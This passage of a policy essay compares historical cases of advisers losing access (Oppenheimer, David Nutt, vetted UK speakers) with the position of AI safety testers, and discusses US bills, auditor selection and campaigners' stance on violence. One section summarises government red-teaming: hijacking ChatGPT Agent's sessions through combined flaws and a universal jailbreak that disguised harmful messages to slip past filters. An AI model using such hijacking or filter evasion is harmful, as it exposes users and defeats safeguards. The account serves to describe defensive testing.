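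In November of that year William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut him off from secrets, and the commission suspended his clearance in December. Most of its charges concerned his old associations, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a closed hearing of about four weeks, a three-man board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority said his conduct over the hydrogen bomb was "sufficiently disturbing" to raise a doubt about his future role. The commission upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, citing his character and associations.

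Oppenheimer had also lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend who had approached him on behalf of the Soviets. The lie was a legitimate concern then and would be now, but the commission had also known about it in 1947. The difference by 1953 was that he had given unwelcome advice and someone who resented him was in charge.

The best comparison is with Isidor Rabi, another physicist on the committee. In 1949 he and Enrico Fermi had written a separate opinion calling the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", stronger language than Oppenheimer had signed. Rabi, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman, kept his clearance. He had no communist relatives and hadn't lied to investigators. Someone with a clean record could evidently give advice that Strauss thought was bad and still keep his clearance. Oppenheimer had kept his despite his old associations while he was useful,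 but lost it when opponents of his advice could use those associations against him.

Oppenheimer's consultancy was due to expire the day after the commission voted. Strauss could have let it lapse without consulting him again. Rabi made this point at the hearing: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period." There would then have been no charges and no transcript.

Oppenheimer never held a clearance again, but he remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a private research centre, almost until his death in 1967. In December 2022, 68 years after his clearance was revoked, the energy secretary vacated the decision.

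His students had no such protection. Rossi Lomanitz, who had worked on the bomb project in his early twenties, lost a university job after refusing to answer a congressional committee's questions in 1949 and spent years in manual work, including tarring roofs. David Bohm, who also refused, lost his position at Princeton and left for Brazil. Courts cleared both men of contempt of Congress. Their treatment suggests that junior people lose their careers, while eminent people lose their access. It is some evidence of how obscure young researchers fare, which we can't learn from the appointments of people like Paul Christiano and Yoshua Bengio.

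### David Nutt and the speakers Whitehall turned away

British governments have dismissed expert advisers for much less. David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises ministers on how strictly to control each drug. In 2009 he compared the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding, and the home secretary told him to apologise. That October a research centre published a lecture in which he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than LSD, ecstasy or cannabis, and criticised the government for tightening the law on cannabis. Alan Johnson, who had since become home secretary, asked him to resign, saying he couldn't be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy.

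Johnson had a point about the chairman's role, because a minister needs to be able to reject advice without the adviser denouncing the decision in public. But Nutt was describing his own field of research, and it isn't clear how he could have discussed drug harms honestly without implying that the law was wrong. Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

The council survived because the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 obliges ministers to consult it before they change the controls on a drug. The act also required it to include members from certain professions, a rule Parliament later removed. When its veterinary member resigned in March 2010, some people questioned whether its advice to ban the stimulant mephedrone was lawful. Ministers could replace Nutt in a few weeks, but they couldn't do without a council, and a few more resignations might have given them a real problem. Nutt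 set up an independent committee on drugs and went on publishing, but he has not returned to the official council.

Nutt had at least criticised policy in his own field while holding an official position. In 2021 the political blog Guido Fawkes objected to the views of an academic who was due to address Home Office staff, and the Cabinet Office responded with guidance on checking speakers, according to the BBC's *Weapons expert cut from government event due to Twitter posts*. In 2022 Kate Devlin, an AI expert at King's College London, became the first person known to have lost an invitation under that guidance.

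She had agreed to give a lunchtime talk to staff at the Ministry of Justice. She learned from an email, seen by The Independent, that the ministry had blocked the talk because she had "made a criticism of government policy via social media". She had criticised the government's planned law on online safety, a subject on which a government might want to hear from someone who works on AI. Devlin (2023) adds that the case against her included a retweet of an account parodying Liz Truss.

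In April 2023 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory withdrew its invitation to Dan Kaszeta, a chemical weapons specialist, to speak at a conference on destroying such weapons. In an email published by Byline Times (2023), the official who cancelled said the vetting rules existed to find out whether speakers had ever criticised government officials or policy, and described the process as impartial. The grounds for excluding him included a post about an Afghan pilot facing deportation, which ended "bloody Tories". LBC counted at least eight speakers excluded under the rules.

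Kaszeta sued. The government first told his lawyers that it had checked him under the 2021 guidance, then admitted that officials had used a stricter, unpublished version from 2022, according to Leigh Day's *Government axes guidance*. The Independent's *Government U-turns on ‘blacklisting’ of speakers critical of Tories from official events* reports that the government withdrew both versions pending a review.

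Neither expert had called for violence or belonged to a group that did. They also lost very little compared with Oppenheimer. Devlin missed a lunchtime talk, and neither expert lost a clearance or a job. But the case shows that officials can turn someone away for a minor reason when doing so has almost no consequences for them, and they would find far more to object to in the posts of a safety researcher who has spent years writing about extinction. Kaszeta could fight back only because an official had put the reason in writing. If the email had said that the programme was full, the guidance might still be in use.

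### Who lost access, and whether the channel survived

In most of these cases individuals lost access and the institution replaced them. The clearest exception is the President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists that Eisenhower brought into the White House in 1957, after Sputnik. Some of its members publicly opposed Nixon's plans for a supersonic airliner and missile defences. In 1973 he abolished the White House science office and let the committee lapse. The official reason was to streamline the White House, but many of the scientists blamed their own public dissent, and they were probably at least partly right.

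| Case | Trigger | Who lost access | Instrument | How long | What happened to the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental and animal groups, 1990s and 2000s | Arson by the ELF and ALF | No known senior insider | FBI investigations, a watchlist and a new criminal law, all aimed at campaigners | Years for some investigations | Survived, and narrowed in 2001 after an election |
| Edward Condon | Alleged communist associations | Condon | Repeated loyalty and clearance reviews | He gave up in 1954 | The National Bureau of Standards survived |
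| J. Robert Oppenheimer | Old associations, a lie to investigators and his advice on the hydrogen bomb | Oppenheimer | Clearance hearing | For life | The General Advisory Committee survived |
| David Nutt | Public criticism of drug policy | Nutt, and members who resigned in protest | Request from the home secretary to resign | He has not returned | The council survived |
| Kate Devlin and Dan Kaszeta | Social media posts | At least eight speakers | Unpublished Cabinet Office guidance | One event each, under rules that lasted about two years | Talks by other experts continued |
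| President's Science Advisory Committee | Members' public dissent, probably | The whole committee | Presidential decision | Three years without a White House science office | Closed in 1973 |

Violence was the trigger in only one row of the table, and in that case the people inside government kept their jobs. Unwelcome advice or criticism appears in four rows. These cases suggest that a safety researcher in an official post is more at risk from telling a minister that a popular policy is dangerous than from a crime committed by a stranger. However, all of these cases became public, and quarrels over policy attract more attention than unanswered applications, so the table may miss people who were quietly turned away.

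Each body's legal basis also seems to have mattered. Acts of Parliament and Congress had created Nutt's council and Oppenheimer's committee, so a minister or chairman who disliked the adviser still had to keep the body itself. The science committee depended only on the president's goodwill, as the US centre depends only on the Commerce Secretary's. Congress restored a science office to the White House in 1976, this time by law. For the three years before that, the head of the National Science Foundation had also served as the government's science adviser, from outside the White House.

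## The price of appearing moderate and ways to depend on it less

If advisers usually lose access for giving unwelcome advice, those who want to keep their access have a reason to soften their advice. Some people who fear AI therefore think the access is not worth protecting, because a researcher would be softening her warnings in return for testing a model that she cannot stop and may never be able to write about.

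This objection to having to appear moderate in exchange for access gives no support to violence. A researcher can legally demand a ban on superintelligence, put the chance of extinction at 90 per cent or resign in protest. Someone who decides that access is worthless loses one practical argument against violence, but the moral argument and the other practical ones still apply.

### What insiders leave unsaid

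The clearest evidence of self-censorship comes from AI companies. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and after the story appeared the company abandoned the practice. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks, and all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

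More recent evidence is second-hand. In autumn 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, released interviews about existential risk with current and former AI company employees. Mowshowitz writes that such interviews usually come from people who have left, because companies discourage current staff from discussing existential risk. He thinks the pressure is mostly cultural, though some staff also lack permission, especially at Anthropic. But people who leave are probably more worried to begin with, so some of the imbalance would exist without this pressure. Many employees did sign the July letter calling for a slowdown, so staff apparently find it easier to speak out as a group.

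There is less evidence about the institutes. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent outside scientists who worked with the US centre a new agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". Anyone who compared it with the old version could guess that these terms were out of favour. No tester at either institute is publicly known to have admitted weakening a finding to keep their job, though anyone who had done so would have good reason not to admit it.

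Some reticence is also good practice. A tester who finds that a model can break into a network has learned nothing from that test about whether AI will kill everyone, so her report is better without her opinion on that question. But if an official asks for her opinion and she gives a milder one than she holds, she misleads him. If she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent and says only that the risk "merits attention", he can't tell how likely she thinks it is. If most insiders do the same, officials will hear alarm only from outsiders and may conclude that the people who have seen the models are calm.

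### What testing has changed

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described changes they had made because of government testers. The US centre had examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The centre's researchers then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI. Their attack worked about half the time and let them control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

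UK AISI looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological weapons. It sent the company more than a dozen reports, some of which led to engineering fixes or further training of the filters. At Anthropic, the government testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks many kinds of forbidden answer. It disguised harmful messages so that the filters missed them. Anthropic says it redesigned its safeguard system instead of fixing only that flaw.

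These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. Still, the details are specific, and the first story makes OpenAI's engineers look slightly foolish, which makes it somewhat more credible.

In all these cases the testers and the company wanted the same thing, because no company wants strangers to hijack its product. No company is known to have cancelled a release because of an institute's finding.

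How much this matters depends on which danger one has in mind. Better safeguards make a model harder for terrorists and hackers to use, so someone who mainly fears them should value the testing highly. A filter on users' requests is much less useful to someone who expects the model itself to escape human control. I suspect that a good part of the disagreement about access comes from this older disagreement about which dangers of AI matter most.

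### Replies from inside and outside

Insiders can answer that their knowledge will be needed if Congress ever makes testing compulsory, since most of the skill comes from handling models that few people can see. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants compulsory reviews, said outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government's. He was arguing for his own bill, but he is probably right about the clearances.

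Safety researchers can also be blunter in private than in public. Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb evil in a secret report and kept his clearance. But outsiders can't check what researchers say in private, and candour achieves little when the listener isn't interested. The US centre's findings barely affected the decisions about Anthropic's models in June 2026, however frankly its staff expressed them.

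Campaigners answer that lawful outside pressure gives officials a reason to listen to the people inside. A minister can leave a tester's report unread if his voters don't care about AI, but once they are angry, he needs someone to tell him what the models can do and what he might propose.

The autumn of 2026 fits this account fairly well. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, the pollster David Shor found that the importance voters attached to AI had risen as much in a week as in the previous year, according to figures that Mowshowitz reproduces. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caucus already had more than two dozen members, who plan to respond to any AI incident by using their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out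 what went wrong. Some of those contacts will presumably be insiders who had trouble getting replies a year earlier.

It is hard to say how much campaigners contributed to this. The break-in at Hugging Face would have worried Congress even without them. In the exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but the question combined the two, so some may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

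The pressure stayed lawful while the demands became very radical. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A legal charity sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Next to a proposed ban, an institute researcher who wants compulsory testing looks cautious. But campaigners shouldn't rely too heavily on that contrast, because the experiments on radical flanks found that extreme demands helped moderates much less consistently than extreme tactics did.

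### Putting the US centre into law

Several bills would give the US centre the legal basis it lacks or would make some form of outside testing compulsory.

| Bill | Date in 2026 | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act | February | Establish the centre within NIST, with no new enforcement powers | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
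| House Science Committee bill | June | Establish the centre and authorise $20 million a year until 2032 | Passed the committee unanimously |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | June | Establish the centre for three years, authorise $100 million a year and have it license auditors | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | July | Require independent audits and incident reports, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | One of its authors is reworking it |
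| American AI Security Act | November | Require developers to give the NSA access before release | Referred to two House committees |

A law would stop a Commerce Secretary from quietly closing the centre, but the bills would leave it vulnerable in other ways. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would limit the centre's assessments of AI systems to public information and information that companies volunteer. Each company would decide what was confidential, and only that company and the centre could see it. Read literally, this would prevent a tester from showing an alarming result to another agency, except as part of anonymous, combined figures.

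The discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is better in one important respect, because it would make it harder for officials to overlook the centre as they did in June. The centre's director would be entitled to join any White House process on AI policy and to send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. The draft would also let the centre charge fees to auditors and large developers, which would make the centre less dependent on Congress but more dependent on the companies it oversees. The draft would keep companies' information secret unless they consented to publication, and would expire after three years.

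The draft would give individual researchers very little protection. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the centre's director and all its other staff, and the section on the centre sets no limit on removing them. Collin Burns would have been just as easy to remove if the draft had been law in April.

Support for the centre is broad. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the main disagreement in committee was over how much money it needed, and that the bill's own sponsor called its figure "insufficient". But the larger package is held up by a dispute over whether federal rules should override state ones. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), reports that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI bill, including $100 million a year for the centre, before Democrats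 take over on 3 January 2027. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, now wants to let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed by the end of November. Passing the centre's bill separately would avoid this dispute, but the larger package would lose a popular item that might help it pass.

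### Protecting the people who do the testing

Congress could require the Commerce Department to give written reasons when it removes one of the centre's staff or withdraws an offer. A written reason gives the person something to dispute, as Dan Kaszeta found when he forced the British government to drop its speaker rules. Officials might also hesitate to withdraw an offer because of a candidate's past employer if they had to put that reason in writing.

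Recent American experience with rules that require reasons for removing officials is discouraging. Since 2022 a president who removes an inspector general, the official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency, has had to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 of them without doing either. A judge ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. Officials can also comply with such a rule by giving a bland reason, such as wanting to move in a different direction. The rule also doesn't help applicants who were never given an interview.

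Recruiting from more varied backgrounds would reduce the damage from any one scandal. If most of an institute's testers come from organisations with the same funder, an attack on that funder threatens most of the team. If only a third do, the institute can keep working, and the other testers can vouch for their colleagues. National laboratories, security services and university computer science departments employ people with relevant skills, as do the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to bring in as assessors.

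An institute that hired fewer people from the AI safety community to look balanced might test models' hacking abilities very well but neglect the risk of loss of control. Hiring people from varied backgrounds also protects the institute more than it protects any one employee, because a director with plenty of staff from outside the safety community can more easily dismiss a safety researcher whom the White House dislikes.

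The same reasoning applies to countries. If several governments test each model, a researcher who loses access in Washington might still have colleagues with access in London or Tokyo. But this works only if one channel can fail without the others, and in September 2026 that was not the case, because the White House could ask American companies to withhold their models from the British. A foreign institute has independent access only to models that its own country's companies build or that its country's laws can reach.

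### When testing is compulsory

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It may appoint independent experts to evaluate models, including members of a scientific panel who must be independent of AI developers. That condition concerns commercial ties, so it would not by itself exclude someone for belonging to a movement.

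These powers cover models that companies put on the European market. A developer can avoid them for a while by launching elsewhere first, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations. The Commission might also hesitate to withdraw an American model if it feared a trade dispute with the United States.

Gottheimer's bill would go further on timing by giving the NSA 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model anyway if the agency missed its deadline. A company could no longer refuse testing because it disliked the testers, which would remove one way for testers to lose access to models.

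But the bill would also move the work into one of the government's most secretive agencies, where nearly everyone needs a high-level clearance. Safety researchers would depend less on companies' goodwill and more on security vetting. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes an alternative from Senator Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Senate Commerce Committee in the new Congress. Under her proposal, both the government and independent experts would test models. Developers would have to give qualified testers the access they need, though someone would still have to decide who qualifies.

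### Who chooses the evaluators

In his September essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could notice problems during training, long before a finished model reached an institute. But no law requires these placements, so each company decides whom to admit unless it gives that decision to someone else.

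METR is an obvious candidate for evaluator because it investigated the Hugging Face attack, but it is also one of the organisations that critics of effective altruism attack most often. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with the White House could choose a large security firm instead and justify the choice by the firm's larger staff, without mentioning METR's affiliations. An evaluator's affiliations could therefore disqualify it even if no rule excluded it.

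Some affiliations should disqualify an evaluator. Because Paul Christiano has ties to both METR and OpenAI, a strict rule on conflicts of interest might bar METR from evaluating OpenAI, regardless of anyone's view of effective altruism. A fair rule would cover financial ties, family ties and recent employment, and would apply equally to a security firm that sells software to the company it evaluates. There would be no reason for it to cover the charities to which an evaluator gives a tenth of her income.

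The second arrangement comes from the White House accord of 29 September, which six technology companies signed. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes a one-page document with four layers of controls and audits, including internal evaluations, an audit by an external firm and a review by the company's board. Trump called these standards "morally binding", which means a court can't enforce them. The summary leaves open who picks the auditor. If the company's managers do, the auditor will know that it could lose next year's contract over a harsh report.

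The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested a remedy for this in an experiment, published in 2013, with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories had been hiring and paying their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain the whole effect. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether an AI system is safe. Still, the arrangement would be a sensible model for the accord, and random assignment would also stop a company from quietly avoiding an auditor because of her associates.

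Under the discussion draft in the House, the US centre would license auditors, and large developers would have to hire one of the auditors it licensed, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The centre would also write the auditors' conflict-of-interest rules and could revoke their licences for breaking the act's requirements. A director who disliked effective altruists could try to bar any auditor with funding from a group that campaigns for AI regulation. That one rule would exclude much of the field, but it would be public, and an excluded auditor could challenge it in court.

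Trump's new Super Intelligence Force makes this a practical worry. Its leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian, and Scott Kupor, who runs the agency that sets the suitability rules for federal employees. There is no sign that either will choose auditors. But according to MeriTalk, Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody knew whether the new AI post would involve writing safety standards or reviewing models.

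### What movements can do

Campaigners can't write the rules on auditors, but they can make themselves harder to confuse with attackers. The simplest step is to condemn violence plainly, both before and after an attack, without adding that they understand the attacker's frustration. A late or grudging statement can make people suspect that the group is embarrassed by the violence rather than opposed to it.

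Sceptics discount condemnation, however, because a group that secretly approved of an attack would condemn it too. PauseAI's statement in April was very clear, but reporters still asked about the suspect's Discord messages. Moderates can also be tempted to condemn too much. If they denounce a peaceful sit-in or a call to ban superintelligence in the language they use for arson, they will help opponents who want the public to see no difference between these things.

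Reporting threats is more convincing because it hurts the group. Stop AI's leaders said that when they feared in November 2025 that Sam Kirchner might get a weapon, they told the police about his alleged assault on a colleague and warned security staff at the big AI companies. This brought the group a lot of bad publicity. It may also have protected people, although nobody can know what Kirchner would have done.

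Most cases are less clear than that one. Daniel Moreno-Gama wrote "Time to actually act" four months before the firebombing, but someone about to write to a senator could just as easily have written it. Suppose a forum has 10,000 members, one of whom is planning an attack, and moderators report him along with 1 per cent of the harmless members. The police would receive about 100 harmless members' names along with the attacker's, and some of those 100 people might later have to explain the report to a security investigator. A sensible policy would be to report specific threats immediately, question people who post ambiguous ones and keep all the messages, though this wouldn't catch an attacker who says nothing online.

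Moderating language is the most disputed of these precautions. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and are more willing to support extreme acts. She notes that before the attack, Moreno-Gama said on a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. She also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group that she links to six deaths and whose leader came from the fringe of the rationalist community. This second example is weaker than it looks, because none of the dead, who included a landlord and a border agent, is known to have worked on AI.

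Abrams proposes that AI leaders be open about the risks while avoiding "doomerism". This is hard to do if they believe the risks are apocalyptic. She lists Anthropic's call for a global slowdown as an example of alarming talk, then quotes the company's chief executive as an example of sober talk.

A narrower rule seems more workable. Campaigners can say how bad they think the danger is, but should avoid saying or implying that ordinary people may use force to stop it. "This could kill everyone" is a forecast that others can dispute, whereas calling named engineers murderers, or saying that somebody has to stop them by any means, suggests violence to an unstable listener. Under this rule, campaigners could still make almost every serious argument about extinction.

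Even careful speakers will have trouble appearing moderate. In a 2023 essay for Time magazine, Yudkowsky wrote that governments enforcing a treaty should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states enforce agreements, and he has since written at length against private violence. Critics have quoted the airstrike remark for years, usually without mentioning the treaty.
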